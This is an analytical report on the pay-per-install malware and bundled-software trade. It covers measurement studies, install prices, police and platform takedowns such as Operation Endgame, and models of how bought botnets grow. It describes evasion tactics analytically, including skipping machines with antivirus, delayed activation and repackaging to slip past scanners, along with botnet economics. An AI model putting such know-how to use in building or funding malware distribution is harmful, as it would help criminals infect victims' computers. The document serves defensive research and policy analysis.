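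| Network | Offers collected | Families flagged in an average week | Median life of a download page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amonetize | 231,327 | 68% | 7 hours |
| Outbrowse | 107,595 | 57% | 45 minutes |
| OpenCandy | 77,581 | 20% | 220 days |
| InstallMonetizer | 30,349 | 85% | 152 days |

OpenCandy mostly distributed games and antivirus software, so a network could do business without relying on unwanted programs. It also had the fewest distinct offers of the four networks.

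The networks helped their buyers avoid detection. A fifth of the distinct offers came with instructions not to show them on computers with particular antivirus products. Some programs could stay inactive for 20 days after installation, by which time few users would connect the sudden advertisements with the download.

The networks also evaded Safe Browsing, the Google system that warns users of Chrome and other browsers about dangerous sites and files. When it began to scan for unwanted programs, the networks repackaged their files in a form it didn't check. Google then extended the scanner and the networks changed the packaging again, a cycle that repeated several times. Amonetize and Outbrowse also moved their download pages constantly, probably to escape a bad reputation. InstallMonetizer left its pages up for months even though it had the highest share of flagged programs, so frequent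 moves don't reliably identify the worst networks.

Thomas and colleagues put the price of an install at $0.10 to $1.50, with American machines the most expensive. They describe these prices as what buyers paid, but took them from public lists meant to attract affiliates. Since the networks kept a share, buyers probably paid more. Even the affiliate rate for an American machine was around ten times what criminal services had charged buyers in 2010–11, although ruzki's price of $1 in 2022 came close to that rate.

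### Sixty million warnings a week

The study's best-known estimate is that commercial PPI drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware. The total comes from Safe Browsing warnings in the second half of 2015, when Google issued an average of 35 million warnings a week about downloads and 28 million about websites that commonly distributed the bundles. Someone who saw a website warning may never have tried to download anything, and one person can trigger many warnings.

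The malware figures, 13.5 million and 9 million, have the same problem, so the ratio is more trustworthy than the total. The ratio still depends on what Google classed as unwanted, and Google sells advertising that ad injectors compete with.

The researchers counted 3.5 million downloads a week for the four networks alone, whether or not a warning appeared. This is a minimum because Google did not have a copy of every downloader. That averages under 900,000 per network, while ZeroAccess by itself was infecting almost a million machines a week in 2012. The legal trade's larger scale may therefore have come more from the number of networks than from the size of each, since the researchers found more than 50 commercial programs recruiting affiliates.

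Affiliates took users from wherever they could, including countries where installs paid little. India accounted for 8.2% of the warnings and the United States for 6.2%, although affiliates earned about 9 cents per install in India. If installs were spread across countries in the same proportions as warnings, the American installs were worth nearly 13 times as much in total as the Indian ones.

### Programs on half the machines

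Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero's *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, also published in 2016, used records from 3.9 million Windows machines whose owners ran Symantec's security software and had agreed to share data. Between January 2013 and July 2014, 54% of these machines had software from a publisher of unwanted programs. The most widespread such publisher was the Israeli PPI company Perion Network, whose software was on about a million of the machines, more than had software from the graphics-chip maker Nvidia.

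The researchers call 54% a lower bound because they counted only programs with a valid signature. But their method could also overcount. They classed a publisher as unwanted if antivirus products had flagged more than 5% of its files, then counted every machine with any of that publisher's software. Some of those machines may have had only its harmless programs.

The records also show which program installed which, so they come closer than most data to showing how much distribution somebody paid for. Of 28.6 million downloads of unwanted programs by a signed program, 7.3 million came from the 24 PPI services the researchers identified:

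7.3 / 28.6 ≈ 26%.

Another 11.5 million downloads were made by unsigned programs, whose makers the researchers couldn't identify. The PPI services' share of all 40.1 million downloads was therefore between 18%, if none of the unsigned programs' downloads belonged to them, and 47%, if all did. A further 19% of the downloads by signed programs came from software makers who paid affiliates directly, as TDL-4's operators did.

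### How much malware came along?

Kotzias and colleagues searched the same records for 70 families of malware. Software from unwanted-program publishers had downloaded malware 5,586 times, and PPI services accounted for 35% of those cases, or about 2,000. Perion's software, for instance, had downloaded Zbot. Malware had downloaded unwanted programs about 11,000 times, or 0.03% of all downloads of such programs. ZeroAccess had installed files from a commercial service called DomaIQ, so its operators, who paid affiliates in the illegal trade, may also have been earning affiliate fees from the legal one.

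The researchers conclude that the two trades were largely separate. They suggest that commercial services kept malware out to protect their standing with security companies, and that criminals could buy installs much more cheaply elsewhere. Their malware counts are probably too low, because they relied on antivirus reports to recognise malware and had reports for only 1.1 million of the 2.6 million files. But the undercount would have to be enormous for malware to be a significant part of the commercial trade.

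### Why the platforms could act

Commercial PPI depended on search and advertising companies it didn't control. Affiliates needed search engines and advertisements to bring them visitors, and many buyers earned their money from advertising. A platform owner can cut off that traffic or revenue without finding a suspect or proving a crime. Police would have to do both, and a consent screen makes the crime harder to prove.

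Google (2015) described a campaign of this kind that was then a little over a year old. Besides the warnings, Google lowered the search ranking of sites that carried unwanted software and disabled advertisements that led to it. It also filtered out advertising space created by ad injectors before advertisers could bid on it. This reduced what a buyer of installs could earn from a machine, and so what an install was worth.

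The Spanish accounts fit this explanation. The three operations took in €202.5 million between 2008 and 2015 and made €23 million in profit, a margin of about 11%. At a seminar on the study, Kotzias (2017) said that revenue peaked in 2013, fell sharply from mid-2014 as several companies introduced new defences, and did not recover. At that margin, a moderate loss of installs could eliminate the profit.

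Download attempts could stay high while revenue fell, because a blocked download produces a warning but no fee. This may explain why Google was still issuing 60 million warnings a week in late 2015, well after the fall began. The timing doesn't prove that the defences caused the fall, and three operations in one country are a small sample.

### What happened after 2016

Thomas and Elices Crespo reported in *New research* (August 2016) that Google had brought bundling companies and antivirus makers together to work on clearer choices for users. Unwanted software had already fallen from 40% of Chrome users' complaints in 2014 to 20% in 2015. By early 2023 the figure was around 3%, according to Google's *Thank you and goodbye to the Chrome Cleanup Tool* (2023), which announced the end of a program for removing such software. In the month before the announcement, only 0.06% of the scans that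 users ran found any.

Google was assessing its own work, and the fall in the share of complaints from 40% to 3% could partly reflect more complaints about other things. Some unwanted software had also moved from ordinary programs into browser extensions, which the cleanup figures may not capture. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

On phones, the platform owner had much more control from the start. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) studied 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Two commercial PPI services, ironSource and Digital Turbine, accounted for 0.2% of all installs and 0.1% of unwanted ones. These figures are lower bounds because the researchers could identify only the installers that the two services place on phones through manufacturers and carriers.

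The researchers estimate that PPI of every kind accounted for at most 4% of unwanted installs. That excludes the 6% made by other pre-installed apps of unclear purpose, which the researchers suspect of installing apps for payment. Even the combined 10% would be well below the quarter they had found on Windows.

IronSource had also run a service on Windows, and its Android business looked much cleaner. On average, only 0.3% of the apps its Android installers delivered were unwanted. The study compares this with 81% on Windows, but that figure is the share of ironSource's own files that antivirus products flagged, not the share of unwanted programs among those it installed, so the comparison can't show how much ironSource improved. Its Android customers included Netflix and Spotify, so legitimate companies were still paying for installs.

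Platform control had made PPI a minor route, but unwanted apps still reached phones. Between 10% and 24% of the devices encountered at least one during the four months, depending on how many antivirus products had to flag an app for it to count as unwanted. Two-thirds of unwanted installs came through Google's own Play store, although the store's rate of unwanted apps was low.

The criminal trade has survived similar defences. Google's Safe Browsing has warned people about malware since 2007, yet in their 2024 conference talk, *Don't be a PUP-pet*, Lenz and Wyke still called PPI networks the most reliable way for criminals to infect machines. Both work for Google, so they had no obvious reason to play down its defences. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to explain the commercial trade's decline. Commercial companies also had advertising income and business relationships to lose, and a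 firm like ironSource could move to a cleaner version of the same business.

Legal and criminal distributors can still get visitors from the same websites. In *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS*, an investigation for the security company Check Point, Bukhteyev (2026) found more than 100 websites, many of them imitating free software projects. When visitors clicked, the sites sent them through a traffic-routing service. Some received the Opera browser, which had also appeared in the bundles of 2015. Others received unwanted programs or an infostealer, depending on factors such as their country and browser. Bukhteyev thinks the sites' operators mainly wanted to make money from traffic, and that malware distributors were among those who received it. VirusTotal had recorded more than 5,000 submissions of the files involved, which suggests a wide reach but is not a count of infected computers.

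## What happens after a takedown?

A takedown usually disables a botnet's control servers but leaves the malware on the victims' computers. Caballero and colleagues argued that even if defenders cleaned every machine, the operator could resume business after modest payments to one or more pay-per-install services, which charged pennies per install in 2011.

The researchers concluded that pay-per-install services were better targets than individual botnets. Many malware operators shared the services, and there seemed to be far fewer services than malware families, so one takedown could hurt many criminals. But other specialists sold much of what a service needs, which could make it easy for someone to recreate the business elsewhere. The researchers therefore recommended finding and arresting the people who ran the services.

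Buyers have some protection against the loss of a supplier. Several of the malware families that the milkers collected came from more than one service, so their operators could probably have moved their orders to another if one shut down. Seizing a service's servers also doesn't remove the malware it has already installed, which reports to the buyers' own servers. Buyers therefore keep their existing botnets until the machines' owners remove the malware.

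The 2011 study did not follow any operator through a takedown. It cites earlier work on the Mega-D spam botnet for the claim about rebuilding. Three of the study's four authors also co-wrote that earlier work.

### Mega-D came back in 16 days

The Mega-D botnet appeared in 2007 and sent a third of all spam at its peak. *Insights from the Inside*, a 2010 conference talk by Cho, Caballero and colleagues, described four months of posing as machines in the botnet. The researchers had been watching for ten days when FireEye attacked it on 6 November 2009.

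The malware contained a list of spare domains to try if its usual ones failed. Besides cutting off the control servers, FireEye registered the spare domains that the operators had not yet registered. Infected machines then contacted FireEye's servers, and from this the company estimated that about 250,000 machines were infected, according to Computerworld's *Good guys bring down Mega-D botnet*. Mega-D's share of the spam seen by the email security company MessageLabs fell from 11.8% on 1 November to less than 0.1% three days later. This drop came slightly before the takedown date that Cho and colleagues give, so the recovery times below could be off by a few days.

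The researchers could still collect Mega-D's email templates from a surviving server. The templates didn't change for a week, but on 13 November they began to direct machines to a new mail server. Sixteen days after the takedown, Mega-D was sending more spam than before. At the time of the talk, about five months later, it accounted for 15% of all spam.

Cho and colleagues considered two explanations. The surviving servers might have redirected the old machines to new control servers, or the operators might have installed Mega-D on new machines. They favoured the second. Mega-D was known to arrive through general-purpose downloaders such as Piptea, and installs cost as little as $6 per thousand. At that price, the operators could have replaced all 250,000 machines for

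250 × $6 = $1,500.

The same number of American or British machines would have cost $25,000 to $45,000 at 2010–11 prices, but a spammer didn't need them.

No one observed the purchase, however, and botnets had recovered without one. A year earlier, an internet provider had disconnected McColo, which hosted control servers for Mega-D, Rustock and a third spam botnet. Spam worldwide fell by as much as 70%. Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* reports that Mega-D's operators spent the next three weeks setting up new servers and re-establishing connections. In March 2010, criminals began reconnecting with their infected machines less than a day after another host, AS Troyak, was disconnected, according to *Huge 'botnet' amputated, but criminals reconnect* (Robertson, 2010). TechTarget reports that Trickbot's operators also quickly restored their servers after Microsoft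 nearly eliminated that botnet in 2020.

Reconnecting an old machine is free, so an operator has reason to buy replacements only for the machines he can't reach. Buying is therefore more plausible in 2009 than in 2008, because many of Mega-D's old machines were now contacting FireEye. But it is still inferred from the speed of the recovery and the low price of installs.

The delay also shows that an operator may have to replace servers as well as infected machines. Cho and colleagues inferred that Mega-D had no backup hosting and needed a week to set up new servers. If its operators did buy infected machines, that delay may have hurt them more than the price of the machines.

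### Cheap machines were not always enough

Rustock's operators could presumably have rebuilt their botnet after the March 2011 raid. Even if each of the 1.6 million infected IP addresses had been a separate machine, replacing them all at the lowest advertised rates would have cost only $11,200 to $12,800. Yet Rustock was still missing when Harnig, the downloader that usually installed it, returned five months later.

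The raid was unusually broad. eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* reports that US Marshals seized servers from five hosting providers in seven cities, and that Microsoft blocked the internet addresses that controlled the botnet. The spam business had also become less attractive after Spamit, one of Rustock's main clients, closed. Either fear of arrest or a lack of customers could explain why the operators didn't rebuild, and neither has much to do with the price of an install.

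ZeroAccess is a similar case. Its operators had once paid for huge numbers of installs, but when they resumed click fraud in 2014 they didn't try to recruit new machines. Caballero and colleagues said only that an operator *could* return by buying installs. These cases are consistent with that, but they show that a low price is a poor basis for predicting that he will. He must also expect the new botnet to earn money and avoid being seized by the police.

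The takedown of Coreflood, which stole banking passwords, came closer to the complete clean-up the researchers had imagined. In April 2011 the FBI replaced the botnet's servers with its own, which sent instructions to disable the malware on victims' computers. An operator can't reconnect to machines where the malware no longer runs, so he has to infect them again or pay someone else for new ones.

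### The same service under another name

Pay-per-install services have often reappeared under new names. Caballero and colleagues traced LoaderAdv through five brands between 2005 and 2011, several of which used more than one web domain to recruit affiliates. The researchers don't say what prompted each change, so we can't tell from this history how the business would have coped with a raid.

The downloader is stronger evidence of continuity after ruzki's service closed. Tavares found that the version of PrivateLoader used by InstallsKey had new encryption, a second way to communicate with its servers, and 34 region codes, one more than in 2022. Somebody was evidently maintaining the old program, although it could have had a new owner.

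SpaxMedia's return as Installstera in 2025 is a similar case. The closure of InstallBank, the linked service, may have shrunk the market, or its affiliates may have moved to the sister business.

These cases support part of the 2011 argument by showing that a brand is easy to replace. They are a weaker test of whether a service can survive a takedown, because an operator who changes brands voluntarily keeps the downloader, the customer list and perhaps the infected machines. In a takedown, police may seize all of the operator's servers at once and learn who the customers are.

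### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, has attacked the loader business more persistently than any earlier effort. In its first round, police made four arrests, searched 16 premises and served summonses on eight suspects.

| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Action against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | Over 100 | Number not given | Four arrests |
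| Early 2025 | Customers of Smokeloader's pay-per-install service | Number not given | Number not given | Five detentions and interrogations |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Trickbot, Qakbot, DanaBot and three others | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | Number not given | One arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | None mentioned |
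| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | None mentioned |

The early 2025 police action targeted the pay-per-install trade most directly. Police used a seized database to identify customers of Smokeloader's operator, "Superstar". These customers had paid for access to victims' machines so they could watch people through their webcams, mine cryptocurrency and install ransomware, among other things. Some of them let the police examine their devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame Continues with Smokeloader Customer Arrests*.

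Smokeloader itself remained in use. Hackread's *Smokeloader Users Identified and Arrested in Operation Endgame* describes attacks with it in December 2024 and a large phishing campaign against customers of Ukraine's biggest bank in February 2025. These attacks don't show that Superstar's service had reopened, because someone with a copy of the program can set up their own servers for it.

The list of targets is better evidence of recovery. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* names Bumblebee and Trickbot among the targets of May 2025, a year after police first acted against them. According to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, a page that collects the campaign's statements, the 2025 round was aimed partly at successor groups that had emerged since the first. Recorded Future observed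 a rapid turnover of loaders after 2024, which fits this account.

Police targeted StealC twice in five months. Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* reports that police dismantled 102 StealC servers in November 2026, "continuing efforts from June". The criminals may have rebuilt after June, or the police may have gone after servers they missed the first time.

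SocGholish shows that the rebuild problem can apply to websites as well as computers. Its operators hacked ordinary sites, such as those of restaurants and garages, and used them to offer visitors a fake browser update that installed the malware. In June 2026 police removed the infection from 14,971 sites. But logins for 1.4 million websites had leaked, so the cleaned sites were about 1% of those that criminals might be able to enter. Unless the other owners change their passwords, SocGholish's operators or their competitors can easily find replacements.

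### Seizures are not results

Europol said the June action had "severely" crippled the malware's distribution, but its figures mostly describe what police seized, not the effect on crime. The Dutch police announcement *Operation Endgame* reports that the seized servers held more than 24 million stolen logins from 384,000 computers. Those figures help show the damage already done, but they don't measure how many computers criminals infected the following month.

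Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, or about 10,000 a day. Comparing that figure with a count made the same way for two weeks in July would have shown whether new infections fell, but neither the June nor the November statement includes a later count.

A takedown can be worthwhile even if the criminals recover. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, cites a US Justice Department estimate that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers and caused about $28.8 million in losses since 2018, or roughly $65,000 a week. If a takedown stopped Gootloader for six weeks and the criminals didn't make up for the lost time, it would prevent almost $400,000 in losses. Losses vary widely around this average, since a single ransomware attack on a company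 can cost far more than that.

### What happened to the downloads

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed before-and-after study of malware delivery, uses download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software who had agreed to share data. The records cover one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016 and show where each file came from and which program fetched it. During that year, police and security companies acted against Dridex, Dorkbot and the group behind Dyre, with very different results.

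Dridex, which stole banking details, grew during a takedown. For 60 days, authorities redirected traffic from its domains to servers they controlled, a technique called sinkholing. The number of servers and web addresses distributing Dridex rose throughout, and didn't begin a lasting decline until March 2016. The authorities may have sinkholed the control servers but not the delivery servers. The operators also had plenty of warning, since police had arrested one of them in August, and they may have expanded in anticipation or retaliation.

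Dorkbot's network activity dropped sharply but briefly after a combined sinkholing and server seizure in December 2015. Before the takedown, several other malware families had been installing Dorkbot on their victims' machines. Far fewer did so afterwards, yet total downloads of Dorkbot barely changed. Its operator may have found new suppliers, or may not have needed any, because Dorkbot was also a worm that could spread through USB drives and instant messages.

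Upatre, a downloader that installed the banking malware Dyre, declined for several weeks after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow in November 2015. In April 2016, Upatre's distributors moved to new domains, many apparently generated automatically, and the number of other programs that installed Upatre increased greatly. Buying installs from more services would produce this pattern. Ife and colleagues could see which program fetched Upatre but not whether anyone had paid for it, and they don't claim that the takedown caused the change.

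The study has no comparison group of similar malware that police left alone, and Dorkbot's activity was erratic even before the takedown. It also tracks malware families, which can have several independent operators. So it describes well what happened after three takedowns, but is a much less reliable measure of what they achieved.

Ife and colleagues also summarise a study by Edwards and others, who modelled the spam from each internet provider before and after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, and the effects lasted longest when the takedown included seizing equipment. These findings fit the brief decline in Mega-D's spam and perhaps the lasting decline in Rustock's.

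Services that attack websites for a fee have recovered at a similar speed. Police seized 15 of the largest in December 2018, and attacks returned to their earlier volume within a few weeks, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). These services are only a rough guide to how pay-per-install markets recover, because their customers buy a short attack and don't need to keep control of anyone's computer.

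### Servers, money or people?

Server takedowns have the most evidence, which suggests that the disruption usually lasts weeks. Seizing the equipment seems to work better than redirecting domains. Even a short interruption may hurt a pay-per-install service more than an ordinary botnet, because its affiliates and buyers can switch to competitors while it is offline. This expectation is reasonable, but the studies above didn't test it.

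Pressure through search results and advertising seems to have had a longer effect, though in a different market. The Spanish bundling companies' revenue did not recover. Criminal services also need search engines and video sites to bring them victims. But if YouTube deletes a criminal affiliate's channel, he can open another, and he has no corporate reputation or advertising contracts to protect.

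The evidence that arrests work is mixed. Upatre declined after the arrests in Moscow, whereas Dridex grew in the months after one of its operators was arrested. Arrests probably do more when they remove people a business can't run without, so arresting a service's leaders should do more than arresting its affiliates, but police often can't reach the leaders. Operation Endgame links SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group it also associates with Dridex, which authorities had tried to stop more than ten years earlier.

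Disrupting payments could plausibly weaken these markets, but the effect hasn't been measured. Payoneer, which handled most of InstallBank's payouts, could have closed the affiliates' accounts. Operation Endgame has taken cryptocurrency exchanges offline and had seized €21.2 million in cryptocurrency by May 2025. One suspect in the 2024 investigation alone had earned an estimated €69 million, according to The Next Web's *Netherlands, France, and Germany lead ‘largest ever’ botnet sting* (2024). In June 2026 police had another €41 million flagged so that its holders couldn't use it. Seizing an operator's savings also removes money he could use to buy a new botnet, but he wouldn't need much because installs cost only a few dollars per thousand.

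Exposing buyers is the newest tactic against the trade and might be the hardest for a service to counter. A service can replace its servers in days, but it can't easily persuade customers that the police don't have its records. Operation Endgame appears to be trying to make customers worry about this. In November 2026, a message in Russian on its website announced that a fourth season had begun and told visitors to think about their next move. Police have not published figures on whether Superstar's other customers stopped buying installs or found a new supplier.

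## How does bought growth differ from an epidemic?

An operator who loses machines to a takedown has to decide how much to spend on replacing them. A worm recovers on its own because its surviving copies keep infecting other machines. Two short equations describe these kinds of growth and help show which defences should work against each.

### How a worm spreads

Computer scientists borrowed the mathematics of worms from the study of disease. Xu, Lu and Xu (2016), in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*, credit Kephart and White with starting this work in the early 1990s. A simple model that allows for cleaning is

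d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *dI*.

Here *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number the worm can infect, and the left-hand side is the change in *I* per day. While nearly all *N* machines are still clean, each infected machine infects *b* others a day. Owners clean a fraction *d* of the infected machines each day, and a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. The factor (1 − *I*/*N*) slows the growth as *I* rises, because more of the worm's attempts reach machines that are already infected.

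While the worm is rare, that factor is close to 1 and the worm spreads if

*b*/*d* > 1.

An infection lasts 1/*d* days on average, so an infected machine infects *b*/*d* others before its owner cleans it. Epidemiologists call *b*/*d* the basic reproduction number. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of such models, gives the same threshold of *b*/*d* = 1. Above this threshold, the number of infected machines levels off at *N*(1 − *d*/*b*).

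The equation assumes that any machine is equally likely to reach any other, which firewalls prevent in practice. It still described the spread of Code Red well, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a version of the equation that leaves out cleaning to the traffic that reached one site. They found that each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour at first, so the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes.

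An earlier version of Code Red had a bug that made every copy attack the same sequences of addresses. Extra copies therefore found few new victims, and the worm grew only linearly. Exponential growth requires new copies to find additional victims.

### Growth out of earnings

The equation for a bought botnet is an illustration, not a fit to any botnet's records. Suppose an operator has *n* machines and each earns *v* dollars a day after running costs. He spends a share *s* of the earnings on installs, which cost *p* each, and loses a fraction *d* of his machines every day. He then buys *snv*/*p* machines a day and loses *dn*, so

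d*n*/d*t* = (*sv*/*p* − *d*)*n*.

The botnet grows if its replacement ratio,

*sv*/(*dp*),

is above 1. This is the number of new machines that one machine's reinvested earnings buy before the operator loses it. It plays the same part as *b*/*d* does for a worm, with *sv*/*p* in place of *b*. But *b* depends on the worm's code and how many machines are vulnerable, whereas *sv*/*p* depends on income, the price of an install and the operator's willingness to spend.

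Suppose that a machine lasts 30 days on average and the operator reinvests half of what it earns. He breaks even when *v* = *dp*/*s*. At $0.07 an install, roughly what ruzki charged for his worldwide mix, this is

(1/30 × $0.07) / 0.5 ≈ $0.005 a day.

At $1 an install, ruzki's price for an American machine, each machine would have to earn about $0.067 a day.

If each of the cheaper machines earned one cent a day, the replacement ratio would be about 2.1 and the botnet would double every 18 days, far more slowly than Code Red. But a buyer can start with 10,000 machines for $700, and Staniford and colleagues point out that a worm spends most of its time infecting roughly its first 10,000.

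### What machines have earned

*Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) estimates the costs and income of four kinds of botnet. It uses a price of $0.0935 per install, the midpoint of advertised prices from around 2011, and assumes that the operator replaces every machine each month.

The most believable case is a botnet of 30,000 machines that floods websites with traffic. It brings in $26,000 a month, the median monthly revenue of a real attack-for-hire service over 24 months. After hosting and payment fees, each machine earns about 2.5 cents a day, and replacing all 30,000 costs $2,805 a month. If half the earnings are reinvested, the replacement ratio is about 4.

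The same calculation for their bank-fraud case gives a ratio of more than 3,000, which no operator could sustain for long. The estimate divides $47 million in thefts among 30,000 targets and counts the cost of only 30,000 installs, but a thief would also have paid for many machines whose owners he couldn't rob. Their click-fraud case has a similar problem. It uses advertisers' losses of $900,000 a day as a guide to the operators' income and assumes that ZeroAccess had 140,000 machines. Wyke's estimate was 140,000 new infections a day, in a botnet of about a million.

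Wyke's figures give a better estimate of ZeroAccess's replacement ratio. If the botnet stayed the same size, they imply that it lost about 14% of its machines each day and that each machine earned 9 to 20 cents a day. If every install had cost the American rate of $0.50, the ratio would have been 1.3 to 2.9 with all the income reinvested, and 0.6 to 1.4 with half reinvested. The real ratio was probably higher because most of the machines were outside the United States and cost less. Even so, ZeroAccess may have had only a moderate margin despite its large income, because it lost machines so quickly.

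The 30-day life in the earlier example may therefore be too long. With a life of seven days, a $0.07 machine would have to earn 2 cents a day to break even, and a $1 machine about 29 cents a day.

### Malware that earns once

An infostealer's operator may earn money from each infected machine only once, when he sells the victim's data. How long the machine stays infected then hardly matters. Growth depends on how much of the cost of one batch of installs he recovers before he buys the next.

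Digital Terminal gives CloudSEK's figures of $0.47 for a stolen log and about $0.07 for an install. These prices suggest that every dollar spent on installs brings back about $6.70. If the buyer reinvested half of that, each batch of installs could pay for a new batch more than three times as large.

This ratio makes the trade look more profitable than it is. Some installs fail or produce nothing worth selling, and some logs never find a buyer. The install figure is also what a service paid its affiliates in 2020, while the log price comes from a 2025 report. A buyer would have paid more than the affiliates received, to cover the service's margin, unless the service sold each machine several times.

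The malware itself may also cost money. Nurmi and colleagues report that a subscription to the infostealer RedLine cost up to $200 a month in 2022. A buyer who paid $200 for the subscription and $70 for 1,000 installs would have to sell about 574 logs at $0.47 each to recover the $270. With 10,000 installs, he would have to sell 1,915, or about 19% of the possible total. Small buyers therefore have much less room for failed installs than the simple ratio suggests.

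### Fixed budgets and limited supply

A buyer may also pay for installs from savings or another business. If he spends a fixed amount *B* each day, he gains *B*/*p* machines a day regardless of how many he already has. The botnet levels off when daily losses equal daily purchases, at

*n* = *B*/(*dp*).

A budget of $50 a day at $0.07 an install buys about 714 machines a day. If each machine stays infected for an average of 30 days, the botnet levels off at about 21,000 machines and gets halfway there in three weeks. Doubling the budget doubles the final size but does not make growth exponential.

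Bought growth has no minimum ratio, since even a tiny budget supports a few machines. In their epidemic models, Xu and colleagues distinguish "push" infection, in which one infected machine attacks another, from "pull" infection, in which a user picks up malware from another source, such as a malicious website. They show that any steady chance of pull infection keeps the malware from dying out, even if it spreads too poorly to survive by push alone. A buyer's payments have the same effect, though the buyer can stop them.

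Supply can also limit growth. If a service infects 5,000 machines a day, Tavares's rough figure for PrivateLoader in early 2024, and each lasts 30 days, a buyer who gets all of them can hold at most

5,000 × 30 = 150,000.

If the botnet whose machines each earn a cent a day starts with 10,000 machines, it reaches 70,000 after about 51 days. Half its income is then $350 a day, enough to buy all 5,000 installs. After that, higher earnings can't make it grow faster unless the operator finds another supplier or pays enough to persuade affiliates to infect more machines.

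| What limits growth | New machines per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between machines | *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) | Grows if *b*/*d* > 1, then levels off as victims run out |
| Reinvested earnings | *snv*/*p* | Grows if *sv*/(*dp*) > 1 |
| Fixed budget *B* | *B*/*p* | Levels off at *B*/(*dp*) |
| Supply of *q* installs a day | At most *q* | Cannot stay above *q*/*d* |

The ceiling applies to each buyer separately, because installs aren't exclusive. Ten buyers could each have a botnet made up of the same 150,000 computers.

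Sharing machines raises *d*. If the extra malware makes owners notice the infection and clean their computers after 15 days instead of 30, every buyer's ceiling falls to 75,000. Every reinvesting buyer's replacement ratio also halves, even for those who bought only one install per machine.

### What each defence changes

Patching a vulnerability lowers *b* for a worm that relies on it. When Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, each infected server compromised about 0.7 others an hour, down from 1.8 in July. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of July's. Even after this patching, the number of infected servers could still double in about an hour.

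Patching can affect a buyer only by making affiliates work harder for each machine, which raises the price *p*. If the price doubles, the replacement ratio halves. But affiliates who hide malware in pirated software may not need a vulnerability, so a patch may have little effect on their prices.

Cleaning raises *d* for both kinds of growth, but the amount needed to stop them differs greatly. At Code Red's original speed, owners would have had to clean each server within about 33 minutes on average to bring *b*/*d* below 1, which no clean-up run by people could have achieved. The bought botnet that earns a cent a day begins to shrink once machines stay in it for less than 14 days on average, and ordinary antivirus updates might be enough to do that.

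When blocked payments stop a buyer from getting new machines, the equation reduces to d*n*/d*t* = −*dn*. If machines stay in the botnet for 30 days on average, he loses half of it in 21 days. A worm doesn't need payments, so it keeps spreading, as Conficker did.

Payment blocks would have to be nearly complete to achieve this. CloudSEK recommends working with Payoneer and other payment companies to stop affiliates' payouts, according to Digital Terminal. Many affiliates could probably have switched to Bitcoin, which the network already used. If the switch made each install cost 10% more, the replacement ratio would fall by only 9%, so a botnet with a ratio of 2 or 4 would keep growing.

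If a takedown removes every machine at once, a botnet funded only by its own earnings can't recover, because it has no income left. An operator with savings can start again, and by spending $50 a day he could have more than 10,000 machines within three weeks. Seizing his savings therefore matters most just after a takedown, when he has no other way to pay for replacements.

### Somebody still has to infect the machines

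The main objection to treating purchase as a separate kind of growth is that someone still has to break into every machine a service sells, so the buyer's growth depends on how those break-ins happen. If an affiliate sells access to his own botnet, and that botnet spreads like a worm, the buyer's supply of installs follows the epidemic equation.

The objection is right about the total number of infected computers. When a service sells another install on a machine it already controls, the buyer's botnet grows but the number of infected computers does not. The replacement ratio describes one operator's botnet, so adding up every buyer's growth would greatly exaggerate the overall spread of malware.

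The infections behind the purchase often don't spread as an epidemic either. A site that offers pirated software infects the computers of people who come looking for it, and the number who come depends on search rankings and demand for free software, not on how many computers the malware has already infected. Xu and colleagues argue that a contact model can't reproduce this pull infection under any settings, because the source lies outside the network of machines that infect each other.

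Contact and paid effort can also work together. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan (2015), in *Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security*, give an equation with both. In the symbols used here, with *x* as the infected share of all computers and *a* as the rate at which the operator's own effort infects clean ones, it is

d*x*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *x*) + *bx*(1 − *x*) − *dx*.

If infected machines can't infect others, *b* is zero and the botnet levels off at a share of *a*/(*a* + *d*). For a small botnet, this is nearly the same as the plateau under a fixed budget. If the operator makes no effort, *a* is zero and only the worm equation remains. A model of Dorkbot, which spread in both ways, would need both terms.

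How strongly payment affects growth therefore depends on how affiliates respond to it. ZeroAccess's growth seems to have depended on its payments, but the available prices and infection counts don't show how many more machines affiliates would infect if a service paid them, say, twice as much. Without that number, it is hard to tell when reinvestment stops producing new infections and only raises the price of existing ones.

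### The operator decides

The second part of the objection is that a person, not the malware, collects the earnings and decides whether to buy more machines with them. A chain of shops that opens new branches out of its profits would follow the same equation, but nobody would say the shops reproduce by themselves. A ratio above 1 means the operator can afford to grow, but he may prefer to keep the money.

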